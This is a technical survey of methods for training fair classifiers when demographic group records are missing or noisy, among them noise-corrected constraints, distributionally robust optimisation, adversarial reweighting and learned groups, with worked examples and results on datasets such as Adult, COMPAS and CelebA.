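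Elzayn and colleagues ran simulations with nine combinations of feature count and amount of labelled data. Their method met the limit in all nine, while training on labelled people alone usually missed it. With 50 features, training on labelled people alone missed the limit even with 10,000 of them. These results show the benefit of the unlabelled data, but the researchers designed the simulations so that the method's main conditions would hold.

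### Corrections with known error rates

A developer who knows how often the predictor mistakes each group for another can correct the estimate without searching for a worst case. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, built this correction into the training constraints. Let $\eta_0$ be the probability that the predictor labels a member of group 0 as group 1, and $\eta_1$ the probability of the opposite mistake. With two groups, the share of all people who are approved members of group 1 is

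$$\Pr(a=1,s=1)=\frac{(1-\eta_0)\Pr(a=1,\hat s=1)-\eta_0\Pr(a=1,\hat s=0)}{1-\eta_0-\eta_1}$$

This is another form of the adjusted count and gives the same answer in the earlier bank example. With more than two groups, a matrix of error rates replaces $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$, and inverting it gives the correction.

The formula can fail when error rates differ between accepted and rejected people, as in the part-time example. The adjusted count with a single set of error rates can fail for the same reason.

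Celis and colleagues limit the ratio between the lowest and highest group rates instead of the difference. Acceptance rates of 0% and 5% differ by only 5 percentage points, but their ratio is zero, so a limit on the ratio is stricter when acceptance rates are low.

Their guarantee applies to a single model, unlike those for the ideal soft-assignment method and for Elzayn and colleagues' procedure. With high probability, the model's training loss is no higher than that of the best fair model, and its ratio falls at most slightly below the target. But the proof needs enormous samples. Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of the other are mislabelled, there are ten features, approved members of each group make up at least 10% of the population, and the ratio may fall short by 0.15. The formula for two groups then requires roughly 60 billion people before it guarantees anything. If the developer's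 error rates are wrong, the guaranteed ratio also falls in proportion to the largest mistake in them.

In the experiments, people were mislabelled at random and the method was given the correct error rates. The table shows accuracy, then the lowest group false positive rate divided by the highest.

| | Adult, sex | COMPAS, race |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80%, 0.45 | 67%, 0.57 |
| Wrong groups, no correction | 76%, 0.78 | 56%, 0.86 |
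| Soft assignments | 70%, 0.76 | 56%, 0.85 |
| Known error rates, target 0.7 | 77%, 0.85 | 64%, 0.72 |
| Known error rates, target 0.9 | 77%, 0.91 | 53%, 0.93 |

The correction did better than soft assignments on Adult, as expected when the error rates are exactly right. On COMPAS, the model with the stricter target was no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer, which is right about 53% of the time. The looser target kept most of the accuracy but left a larger gap between groups. Celis and colleagues also describe measuring fairness on test data with the same random mislabelling. Such mislabelling usually makes groups look more alike, so the ratios for the real groups may be lower.

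### The worst case for equalized odds

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, studied a developer who knows how many mistakes the predictor makes in each direction but nothing about whom they affect. Suppose the predictor mislabels a fraction $U$ of the population, with equal numbers of mistakes in each direction. If $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_0$ are the shares of the population that would repay and have the label group 1 or group 0, the gap in true positive rates satisfies

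$$|\Delta|\le|\hat\Delta|+\frac U2\left(\frac1{\hat r_1}+\frac1{\hat r_0}\right)$$

With a predictor that is 96% accurate and $\hat r_1=\hat r_0=0.25$, the last term is $0.02\times8=0.16$, so a model with no estimated gap could have a true gap of 16 points. The bound is this large even for a good predictor because all the mislabelled people might be people who would repay.

The bound applies if each guessed group's true positive rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. In this example, the rate must be between 8% and 92%. A developer can check this without real group records, which is an advantage over methods that assume mistakes in guessing groups are unrelated to the decisions.

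When the mistakes are balanced, the last term does not depend on the model, so making the estimated gap zero gives the smallest bound. When they are unbalanced, the model with the smallest bound has a small estimated gap. Bharti and colleagues find the model with the smallest bound by adjusting the decisions of a trained model, and leave training one from scratch to future work.

They tested this on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, with a model that detects abnormalities. A neural network predicted patients' sex from the images and was wrong 2.3% of the time. The adjustment lowered the worst-case gap in true positive rates from about 10 percentage points to 6, with a small loss of accuracy. Making the model fair to the predicted groups left a larger worst-case gap but a smaller true gap. Bharti and colleagues point out that a developer without group records cannot measure the true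 gap and can only control the bound. But their result also shows that the model with the smallest worst-case gap may not be the fairest.

### When people choose whether to disclose

The error rates and covariances in these methods come from people whose group is recorded, who may differ from those who decline to answer. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of such differences to future work.

A bank can instead treat the people who decline to disclose their group as a guessed group of their own and consider the worst case for them. Suppose that 400 applicants in each group disclose their membership and another 200 applicants decline, and that the bank approves half of each of these three sets. There is no gap between the groups among the people who disclosed, so a constraint on them, like the one in the method of Mozannar and colleagues, is satisfied. But if all the approved people who declined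 belong to group 0 and all the rejected ones to group 1, the true acceptance rates are 60% and 40%.

The gap could therefore be as large as 20 points in either direction, whatever people's reasons for declining. If only 50 of the 1,000 applicants had declined, with the same approval rates, the gap could be at most 5 points. Persuading more people to disclose their group may tighten the guarantee more than a better training method would.

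## Objectives that use no group information

Every method so far needs some information about groups, such as a few group records or the error rates of a group predictor. A developer who has neither cannot estimate the gap between groups, but can still see how badly the model predicts each person's outcome. Some training methods use these losses to help the people whom the model serves worst. If $R_k(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $k$, the ideal is

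$$\min_\theta\ \max_k\ R_k(\theta)$$

Max-min fairness comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. A developer who doesn't know the groups cannot compute the worst-off group's loss, but can minimise an upper limit on the loss of every group above a certain size.

### Limiting the loss of an unknown group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, derived such a limit with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Their method searches for the worst case starting from the whole training set, whereas the robust method in the previous section searched near each guessed group. The developer assumes only that the smallest group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set.

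The limit depends on a threshold $\eta$. Let $(\ell-\eta)_+$ be the part of a person's loss above the threshold, or zero if the loss is below it. A group's average excess is at most the square root of its average squared excess. Since the group contains at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, its average squared excess is at most $1/\alpha$ times the population's. Therefore

$$R_k(\theta)\le\eta+\sqrt{\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}$$

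Hashimoto and colleagues use this form with $2(1/\alpha-1)^2+1$ in place of $1/\alpha$. The limit still holds but is looser than necessary. For a minimum group size of 20%, their factor is 33 instead of 5, which would protect groups as small as 3%.

With $\eta$ fixed, training minimises the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$, which weights each person's gradient in proportion to $(\ell-\eta)_+$. If $\eta=0.5$, a person with a loss of 0.3 has no influence on the training step, while a person with a loss of 1.5 has ten times the weight of someone with a loss of 0.6. The weights change at every step as the losses change. The developer repeats the training with other thresholds and keeps the one that gives the lowest limit.

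A developer without group records may not know the size of the smallest group either. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, suggest estimating it with randomised response, in which no single answer reveals a person's group with certainty. If the groups are men and women, each person flips a coin and states their sex truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If a share $\beta$ of people answer "female", the real share of women is about $2\beta-0.5$. For example, if 35% answer "female", about 20% are women.

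### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with services that retrain on their users' data. If a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with a minority accent, people with that accent may stop using it. The next version is then trained on fewer examples of their speech and may recognise it even less accurately.

They simulated this process with two groups of equal size and a classifier that was initially accurate for both. Each group gained 1,000 users per round and lost users in proportion to the classifier's error rate. With ordinary training, small random differences grew, and in most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

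Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. Paid workers retyped tweets in one dialect, rated the system and answered whether they would keep using it. The researchers then simulated how the number of users would change. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) raised the median satisfaction rating for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. The dialect labels were estimates, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed.

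### A disadvantaged group or wrong records

The people with the highest losses may have nothing in common except errors in their records. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them in group 1, and assumes that each group makes up at least 10% of applicants. In one case, the model gives the recorded outcome a probability of 90% for everyone in group 0 but only 40% for everyone in group 1. In the other, it gives everyone's real outcome a probability of 90%, but the bank has recorded the wrong outcome for 10% of each group.

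| | Poor predictions for group 1 | Wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| People with the highest 10% of losses | All 100 members of group 1 | 10 members of group 1, 90 of group 0 |
| Their average loss | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| Average loss in group 1 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Average loss in group 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

With a threshold of 0.5, DRO gives weight only to group 1 when the predictions are poor, as a developer would want. When the records are wrong, it gives weight only to the mislabelled people, although the model works equally well for both groups. If the mislabelled people's features look like everyone else's, the only way to lower the highest 10% of losses is to make the model less confident. Those losses are lowest when the model predicts a probability of 50% for every outcome, which raises the average loss in both groups to 0.69 and makes the predictions useless.

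Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that a set of outliers can look just like a minority group. They also consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by restricting which people can be given more weight. Their method, ARL, uses a second model, called the adversary, to assign the weights. The adversary's inputs are each person's features and recorded outcome, but not their loss, so it can raise the weight only of people it can distinguish by those features and outcomes. For example, it might give more weight to applicants from certain postcodes who repaid their loans. The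 method depends on group membership being related to the features and outcomes.

The adversary gives each person a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and the program converts these numbers into weights:

$$w_i=1+n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

For four people with outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The average weight is always 2, so the adversary cannot increase the loss by raising all the weights. Everyone also has a weight of at least 1, whereas DRO ignores people below its threshold.

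Training alternates between two updates:

1. The program holds the weights fixed and changes the classifier, or learner, to reduce the weighted prediction loss.
2. It holds the learner fixed and changes the adversary to increase the same weighted loss.

The learner in the experiments was a neural network with two hidden layers, and the adversary was linear. A more flexible adversary can identify smaller groups but is more likely to single out outliers.

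Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one. They used people's real race and sex only to evaluate ARL. Two of the comparison methods, a fairness penalty and a scheme that gives more weight to people from smaller groups, also needed this information for training. The table gives the overall AUC, then the AUC of the worst-served group.

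| | Adult | Law school | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.898, 0.867 | 0.813, 0.790 | 0.748, 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.899, 0.869 | 0.709, 0.683 | 0.699, 0.616 |
| ARL | 0.907, 0.881 | 0.823, 0.798 | 0.743, 0.658 |
| Fairness penalty with real groups | 0.847, 0.835 | 0.826, 0.805 | 0.730, 0.645 |

ARL raised the worst group's AUC by about 1 point on Adult and the law school data but lowered it by 1.6 points on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that it did worse on COMPAS because the outcomes are too noisy and the features contain too little information about race, which a linear model could predict with only 61% accuracy.

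On the Adult dataset, ARL raised the weights of misclassified people, but also of all high earners, including those the learner classified correctly. Only 23% of people in the data have high incomes, so some of the improvement may have come from balancing the two outcomes, not only from helping disadvantaged groups.

Wrong records can also harm ARL. The adversary receives the recorded outcome as input, so it can pick out people who look creditworthy but have a default on record. Lahoti and colleagues set DRO's minimum group size to 20% and reversed random outcomes in Adult. Both ARL and DRO got worse. They performed about equally well until more than 20% of outcomes were wrong, after which DRO deteriorated much faster.

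### Equal losses with unequal acceptance rates

A model can succeed at max-min fairness and still have a large demographic disparity. Suppose that two groups have 100 applicants each and that half of each group would repay. The model gives everyone a score of either 0.9 or 0.1:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay and approved | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Would default and approved | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
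| Wrong decisions | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Average loss | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All approved | 30% | 70% |

The groups have equal losses, but the gap in acceptance rates is −40 points. The model also violates equalized odds, because it errs in group 1 only by rejecting people who would repay and in group 0 only by approving people who would default. If it made ten mistakes of each kind in each group, the losses would not change, but the gap would be zero. An objective based only on losses does not distinguish between these two models.

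Both groups in this example repay at the same rate, so correcting every mistake would close the gap. In the loan example at the start, however, a perfect model had no loss in either group but still had a demographic disparity of −15 points.

Improving the worst-off group's performance can also conflict with reducing the gap between groups. Max-min fairness favours group losses of 0.2 and 0.4 over equal losses of 0.5, since the worst-off group does better, but a penalty on the gap can favour the equal losses. In Lahoti and colleagues' comparison, the fairness penalty reduced the difference in false positive rates between men and women to 2–5 points, but on Adult and COMPAS the worst group's AUC was lower than with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey of research on incomplete group data that improving the worst group's performance does not necessarily improve parity,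 though some studies have found that it helps with equalized odds.

### Sharing knowledge between models

Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, measured the gaps directly and proposed a different method, Reckoner. They had noticed that an ordinary classifier was often less fair when it was more confident. On COMPAS, the differences in error rates between Black and white defendants were at most 13 points among predictions with less than 60% confidence, but 35 to 37 points among those with more than 80%. They think the classifier learns bias from the recorded outcomes and repeats it with high confidence.

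Reckoner splits the training data into high-confidence and low-confidence parts at a 60% threshold and trains a network on each. The high-confidence network then predicts outcomes, and the low-confidence network trains briefly on those predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. Reckoner mixes the two networks' parameters, updates the high-confidence network on the recorded outcomes, resets the low-confidence network to its state after initial training, and repeats the process. It also adds learned noise to the features to make the network rely on fewer of them.

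Ni and colleagues evaluated the models using the real groups, which are race for COMPAS and New Adult and gender for CelebA. The table gives accuracy, the absolute demographic disparity, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, all in percent. Knowledge distillation, an earlier method by Chai, Jang and Wang, trains one model on the probabilities that another produces.

| | COMPAS | New Adult | CelebA |
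|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 64.9, 25.3, 23.1 | 85.2, 12.2, 11.6 | 77.1, 19.0, 17.2 |
| ARL | 65.3, 25.4, 23.0 | 85.4, 13.1, 11.8 | 78.9, 19.5, 17.5 |
| Knowledge distillation | 63.5, 19.5, 21.3 | 84.6, 10.6, 10.3 | 80.9, 15.3, 11.4 |
| Reckoner | 64.9, 20.7, 17.5 | 85.4, 9.8, 5.8 | 79.5, 13.9, 11.6 |
| Reckoner without knowledge sharing | 64.4, 21.2, 18.0 | 85.5, 9.1, 4.8 | 78.0, 13.2, 11.0 |

DRO and ARL left a disparity of about 25 points on COMPAS. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training, but Kenfack and colleagues' unconstrained logistic regression had a disparity of 28.5 points on the same dataset, so the two methods may have reduced the disparity very little.

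Reckoner did better than DRO and ARL, but probably not because of knowledge sharing. Without knowledge sharing, Reckoner is a single network with noise added to its features. This version was almost as fair as the full one on COMPAS and fairer on the other two datasets. Much of Reckoner's advantage may therefore come from the noise or from the way Ni and colleagues trained the network.

### Choosing weights by gradient

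Newer max-min methods try to separate badly served groups from outliers by looking at gradients, which show how each person's data would change the model. Li and colleagues start from a simpler limit than Hashimoto's. No group with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population can have an average loss above the average of the highest fraction $\alpha$ of losses. At each step, they calculate the average gradient $g_{\text{worst}}$ of the people with those losses, then give each person $i$ a weight proportional to

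$$\max\big(0,\ g_{\text{worst}}\cdot g_i\big)$$

The method can give more weight to a person with a small loss if training on their data would also help the people with the highest losses, and it gives no weight to a person with a large loss if their gradient points the other way. Another version removes people whose gradients are unlike anyone else's. This can catch isolated errors, but the 100 wrong records in the earlier example could form clusters and remain in the data.

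Li and colleagues compared their method with DRO and with Blind Pareto Fairness, which also protects every group above a minimum size but requires that no other model have a lower loss for all groups. They divided people into four groups by sex and race, or by sex and age for CelebA. The table gives overall accuracy, then accuracy in the worst group.

| | Adult | Law school | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
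| DRO | 76.3%, 69.7% | 79.9%, 56.1% | 54.9%, 47.7% | 52.2%, 45.9% |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 82.1%, 76.9% | 87.0%, 75.9% | 59.9%, 56.4% | 92.9%, 90.3% |
| Gradient weights | 84.4%, 79.8% | 87.2%, 77.4% | 66.3%, 64.6% | 92.4%, 91.1% |
| Max-min training with real groups | 85.3%, 81.2% | 88.3%, 78.7% | 66.4%, 63.9% | 92.9%, 91.6% |

The gradient weights performed almost as well as training with the real groups. DRO did poorly, partly because the smallest groups made up only 3% to 9% of each dataset, which makes its limit extremely conservative. The methods received some group information, because Li and colleagues calculated the minimum group size from the real groups. Their comparison also omits ordinary training, so it does not show how much any method improved the worst group's accuracy.

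*Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) modifies ARL so that people with similar gradients get similar weights. The method connects each person to the few others whose gradients in the network's last layer are most similar, and the adversary bases each person's weight on both the person and these neighbours. This makes an outlier with ordinary neighbours less likely to receive an extreme weight.

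On COMPAS, the method raised the worst group's AUC from 0.41 to 0.45 and reduced the equalized odds gap from 42 to 29 points compared with ordinary training, but overall AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.57. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5, so the worst group's predictions were still worse than chance. Weaker predictions may partly explain the smaller gap, since a model that gives everyone the same score has no gap.

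Luo and colleagues left group membership out of the loss, but they stopped training when the worst group's performance on validation data no longer improved, which a developer without group records could not do. ARL had an overall AUC of 0.56 on COMPAS in Luo and colleagues' tests but 0.74 in Lahoti and colleagues' tests, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

### Learning the groups as well as the model

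A single model may have to serve some people badly to serve others well. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, therefore train several classifiers and a group classifier that assigns each person to one of them. The groups are whatever division of the population works best, and need not correspond to race or sex.

Their fairness notion has two requirements. Each learned group's classifier must be at least as accurate for that group as a single classifier trained on everyone, and at least as accurate as any other group's classifier. If $e_k(h)$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ in learned group $k$, $h_0$ is the single classifier and there are $K$ groups, the objective is to maximise

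$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[e_k(h_0)-e_k(h_k)+\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\big(e_k(h_j)-e_k(h_k)\big)\Big]$$

In practice, they maximise a smooth substitute in which each person belongs partly to every group. They also add a penalty for uneven group sizes, because without it the program tended to put most people in the same group.

On a German credit dataset, two classifiers with learned groups were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a single classifier and 65.9% for separate classifiers for men and women. On the Adult dataset, where the separate classifiers were split by race, the figures were 83.4%, 81.3% and 80.7%. Learned groups can therefore be more useful for prediction than legally protected groups.

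Their main fairness score is the share of people for whom no available classifier would have done better than the one they were assigned. On the Adult dataset, it was 90.7% with learned groups and 91.6% with separate classifiers by race. The score is hard to interpret on its own because giving everyone the same classifier would make it 100%.

The requirements also apply only to the learned groups. Suppose a learned group contains 80 people from group 0 and 20 from group 1. The single classifier correctly classifies 60 of the 80 and 16 of the 20, while the new one correctly classifies 72 and 10. Accuracy in the learned group rises from 76% to 82%, so the new classifier passes the comparison with the single one, but accuracy for the members from group 1 falls from 80% to 50%.

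Cai and colleagues also report that their method reduced the largest difference in accuracy between groups by 2.9 points on Adult and by 7.9 and 10.3 points on two COMPAS tasks. They present this as evidence of parity, but groups with equal accuracy can still have very different acceptance rates, as in the example with a 40-point gap.

### Health data

Max-min fairness suits medicine better than lending in some respects. Luo and colleagues point out that disease rates differ between groups, so equal rates of positive predictions may be wrong. They tested their method on predicting future diagnoses from the records of 53,423 intensive-care patients, counting a prediction as correct if the diagnosis was among the model's top 20. The method raised accuracy in the worst group from 19.3% to 20.5% but lowered overall accuracy from 24.6% to 23.3%.

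Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk argue in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* that research limited to legally protected groups can miss other patients whom a model serves badly. They draw on a review of 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and three case studies at Stanford Health Care.

The approach has also been applied to data from wearable sensors, which often come without demographic records. *Fairness Without Demographics in Human-Centered Federated Learning* (Roy, Sharma and Salekin, 2024) adapts it to federated learning, which trains a shared model while people's data stay on their own devices. *Ethical Fairness without Demographics in Human-Centered AI* (Roy, Sharma and Salekin, 2026) introduces Flare, which learns hidden subgroups and discourages improvements for one subgroup that harm another. The paper reports that Flare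 was fairer than earlier methods in tests on physiological, behavioural and diabetes data. Its standard, "ethical fairness", concerns how well the model performs for each subgroup, so it does not require equal rates of positive predictions.

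## Setting the fairness weight and counting the cost

A developer who trains with a mixed loss has to choose the fairness weight, $\lambda$, which controls how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The effect of a given weight depends on how the penalty measures unfairness and on whether the program sums or averages the losses, so a weight of 5 can be mild in one system and extreme in another. Developers therefore usually train models with many weights, measure the accuracy and gap of each, and choose among the results.

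### Accuracy–fairness curves

Plotting each model's accuracy against its gap gives an accuracy–fairness curve. The curve starts at the ordinary model, with $\lambda=0$, and larger weights usually lower both the gap and the accuracy. The curve is rarely smooth, because training involves chance and the penalty only approximates the gap that the developer measures afterwards. A larger weight sometimes produces a larger gap, which makes the curve double back. Researchers reduce the noise by averaging several training runs for each weight.

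When the group predictor's errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, the weighted estimator shrinks every gap by the same factor. A curve drawn with these estimated gaps still ranks the models correctly, but the developer will choose too small a fairness weight because the gaps look smaller than they are.

The ranking itself fails when training changes the hidden gap. In the earlier example with two neighbourhoods, the penalty moved the estimated gap from −12 points to zero, while the true gap widened from −12 to −20. The penalised model therefore looks the fairest on a chart of estimated gaps, although its true gap is the largest.

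The estimated gap also makes models trained on it look fairer than they are. For example, a model trained with real groups might have a true gap of 2 points and an estimated gap of 5, while one trained with estimated groups has a true gap of 8 and an estimated gap of 1. Comparing estimated gaps would favour the second model, and only real group records can correct this.

### Three costs

A fair model can be less accurate than an ordinary one for three reasons. Suppose a bank's unconstrained model is right 85% of the time. A model trained with everyone's real group, and with a true gap of at most 4 points, is right 83% of the time. The best model the bank can train with estimated groups, at the same true gap, is right 82% of the time. But the bank does not know the true gap, so it sets a much stricter limit on the estimated gap to be safe, and accuracy falls to 79%. Of the 6 points lost, 2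 come from the fairness requirement, 1 from not knowing the groups, and 3 from guarding against estimation error.

The share of the accuracy loss that comes from fairness itself, rather than from not knowing the sensitive attribute, varies greatly. When Wang, Guo and colleagues trained their robust methods on the Adult dataset, fairness itself lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but protecting against a predictor of the sensitive attribute that was wrong half the time lowered it by about 7 points. The method of Elzayn and colleagues was usually within 2 points of the accuracy achieved by training with everyone's real race.

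Such comparisons are valid only between models with the same true gap. Otherwise, a method may lose little accuracy simply because it has done little to reduce unfairness. Not knowing the groups may also leave a larger gap without reducing accuracy.

### What fairness itself costs

The accuracy lost by reducing demographic disparity depends partly on how much the groups' outcomes differ. In the loan example at the start, 60% of group 1 and 75% of group 0 would repay. If a bank approves 75% of group 1, it must be wrong about at least 15% of that group, however good its model is. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its acceptance rate and the share of its members with a good outcome. It follows that the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their shares of good outcomes minus the demographic disparity, a bound that *FairSplit* takes from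 Zhao and Gordon.

Even a bank that could foresee every repayment would therefore have to make mistakes to reach a disparity of zero. It would make the fewest by approving 30 people in group 1 who will default, which means misjudging 5% of all applicants. If it allowed a disparity of 5 points, it would need to approve only 20 of them.

The bound has no effect while the disparity is larger than the difference in outcomes, so the first reductions in disparity may not reduce accuracy. In one CelebA task, the model predicts whether annotators called a face attractive, and the difference in outcomes between men and women is 40 points. Ordinary training gave a disparity of 52.8. An adversarial method reduced it to 45.9, and average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose from 84.5% to 84.9%. *FairSplit* reduced the disparity to 18.3, well below the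 difference in outcomes, and average precision fell to 80.4%.

To isolate this effect, the researchers resampled photographs so that the share of people smiling differed by a chosen amount between men and women. They kept the sample size, the overall share of smiles, the share of each sex and the training settings the same. All figures are in percentage points.

| Difference in outcomes | Disparity, ordinary training | Disparity, *FairSplit* | Average precision lost |
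|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

The same weight reduced accuracy seven times as much in the last row as in the first. A developer cannot copy a weight from a published experiment and expect a similar trade-off.

The loss of accuracy also depends on whether the features that predict the outcome reveal the group. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, simulated both cases. When the outcome depended mainly on a feature that revealed group membership, the error rate ranged from about 10% to 30% as they raised the fairness weight from 0 to 3. When it depended mainly on a feature that was uninformative about the group, the error rate stayed between about 18% and 25%.

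A fairness penalty can worsen other measures of fairness as well as accuracy. In *FairSplit*'s comparison on Adult, an earlier method, FairMixup, cut demographic disparity from 19.4 points to 1.1 but widened the gap in true positive rates from 9.3 to 32.6. *FairSplit* reached a similar disparity with a true positive rate gap of 8.2. Both methods had an average precision of 72.9%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and disparity would miss this difference.

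### The best prediction when the group is off limits

The models in this report generally do not use a person's group when they make a prediction, even if training does. Divol and Gaucher (2024) worked out how accurate such a model can be in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*. They looked for the prediction with the smallest squared error among those that have the same distribution in two groups. They assumed perfect knowledge of the population, so their result is a limit for any training method.

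Under mild conditions, the best fair prediction for a person depends on only two numbers. One is the best unconstrained prediction, which is the average outcome among people with the same features $x$. The other shows which group those features are more typical of:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\Pr(s=1\mid x)}{\Pr(s=1)}-\frac{\Pr(s=0\mid x)}{\Pr(s=0)}$$

This $\Delta(x)$ is defined for a set of features $x$, unlike the gap $\Delta$, which is defined for a whole model. It is positive for features that are more common in group 1 and negative for features that are more common in group 0. If the groups are equally large, a person with an 80% probability of being in group 1 has $\Delta(x)=1.6-0.4=1.2$.

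The best fair model therefore estimates people's groups from their other features. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay can get different predictions because one has features more typical of group 1, and those features may have nothing to do with repayment. Divol and Gaucher call this indirect disparate treatment, meaning that the model treats people differently according to their group without using it directly.

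They also proved that any fair model of this kind must sometimes reverse the order of people within a group. Suppose two applicants in group 1 have repayment probabilities of 50% and 48%, but the first has features more typical of group 0. A fair model may lower the first applicant's prediction and raise the second's, so that the less creditworthy applicant gets the higher prediction.

The proof is by contradiction. If a fair model kept the original order within each group, each fair prediction would correspond to one unconstrained prediction. Since people with the same features can belong to either group, this correspondence would have to be the same in both. But the fair predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so the unconstrained ones would too, and the unconstrained model would already have been fair. The proof holds only if no one's features reveal their group with certainty.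 A model that may use the group directly can avoid these reversals by adjusting each group separately.

Divol and Gaucher also found that developers who train a fair score and choose the approval threshold later may not get the best fair classifier. Applying a threshold to the best fair score gives the best fair classifier at every threshold only if everyone accepted by a stricter classifier is also accepted by a more lenient one. The best fair classifiers do not always meet this condition.

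Generali Lince and colleagues extended the theory from perfect fairness to the whole trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness. They minimize squared error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far apart the groups' predictions are. The solution pairs people whose features are typical of group 1 with people whose features are typical of group 0, then moves the two predictions in each pair towards each other. With a penalty on squared distance, the difference between the paired predictions is divided by $1+\lambda(|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|)$, where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two people's values of $\Delta(x)$.

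For example, if a pair has predictions of 0.40 and 0.60 and values of 1.2 and −0.8, setting $\lambda=1$ shrinks the difference between the predictions to a third of its size, and they become 0.48 and about 0.55. The first prediction moves further because that person's features are more informative about their group. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, both predictions approach 0.52. The theory also determines who is paired with whom, and the pairs can change with $\lambda$.

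Using total variation distance as the penalty gives a different kind of compromise. It measures how many people's predictions fail to match, regardless of how far apart they are, so moving two predictions closer together doesn't reduce the penalty unless they become equal. The best model then merges the pairs that it can merge with little added error and leaves the others unchanged. Two models halfway along their curves can therefore differ in whether everyone loses a little accuracy or some people lose a lot. In experiments, the squared-distance penalty generally gave the better trade-off, even when the researchers measured unfairness by total variation.

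They compared curves on the community crime data and on a dataset of 20,649 law students, with first-year grades as the outcome. With the squared-distance penalty, models that did not receive the group at prediction time performed nearly as well as models that did. But the researchers had everyone's group when they fitted the correction, so the comparison does not measure how much performance would suffer without group records.

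### Missing and wrong records

*FairSplit* comes closer to measuring that cost in its tests with incomplete records. The method divides a network's internal features into one part that the classifier uses and another that absorbs information about the sensitive attribute. People whose sensitive attribute is missing count only towards the prediction loss. The task was again to predict attractiveness in CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

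| Records of sex | Demographic disparity | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.8 | 84.5% |
| All correct | 18.3 | 80.4% |
| 10% missing | 21.8 | 81.0% |
| 30% missing | 28.0 | 81.4% |
| 50% missing | 36.7 | 83.3% |
| 70% missing | 46.5 | 84.4% |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 | 82.8% |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 | 85.5% |

As more records go missing, average precision rises because training becomes more like ordinary training. A developer who tracked only precision might conclude that the missing records had done no harm.

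Wrong records did more damage than missing ones. With 30% of records wrong, the penalty had no effect on the disparity. This may be partly because random mistakes weaken the penalty. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the covariance between the labels and any feature falls to 40% of its true value. *FairSplit*'s penalty grows with the square of such covariances, so it falls to 16%, which is like cutting the weight to about a sixth.

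The researchers kept all settings the same when they removed or altered records. A larger weight might have recovered some of the lost fairness, with some loss of precision. The table therefore gives one point on each of seven curves, apart from their shared starting point, the model with no penalty. The whole curves are needed to tell how much of the damage comes from poor records and how much from too small a weight.

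The model with all records also shows how the rule for choosing a weight determines the reported loss of precision. *FairSplit* considered every setting that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision on validation data, and reported the one with the smallest disparity. The chosen model's precision of 80.4% is almost exactly 95% of the ordinary model's 84.5%. With a floor of 98%, the reported loss would have been smaller and the disparity larger.

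### Groups inferred without any records

Lin and Booth tried to train generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, without any group records. Their method first fits a mixture model, which divides people into clusters by a few features thought to be related to the sensitive attribute. On the Adult dataset, these features were age, marital status and relationship status. The method then uses the probability of belonging to each cluster as the membership probability.

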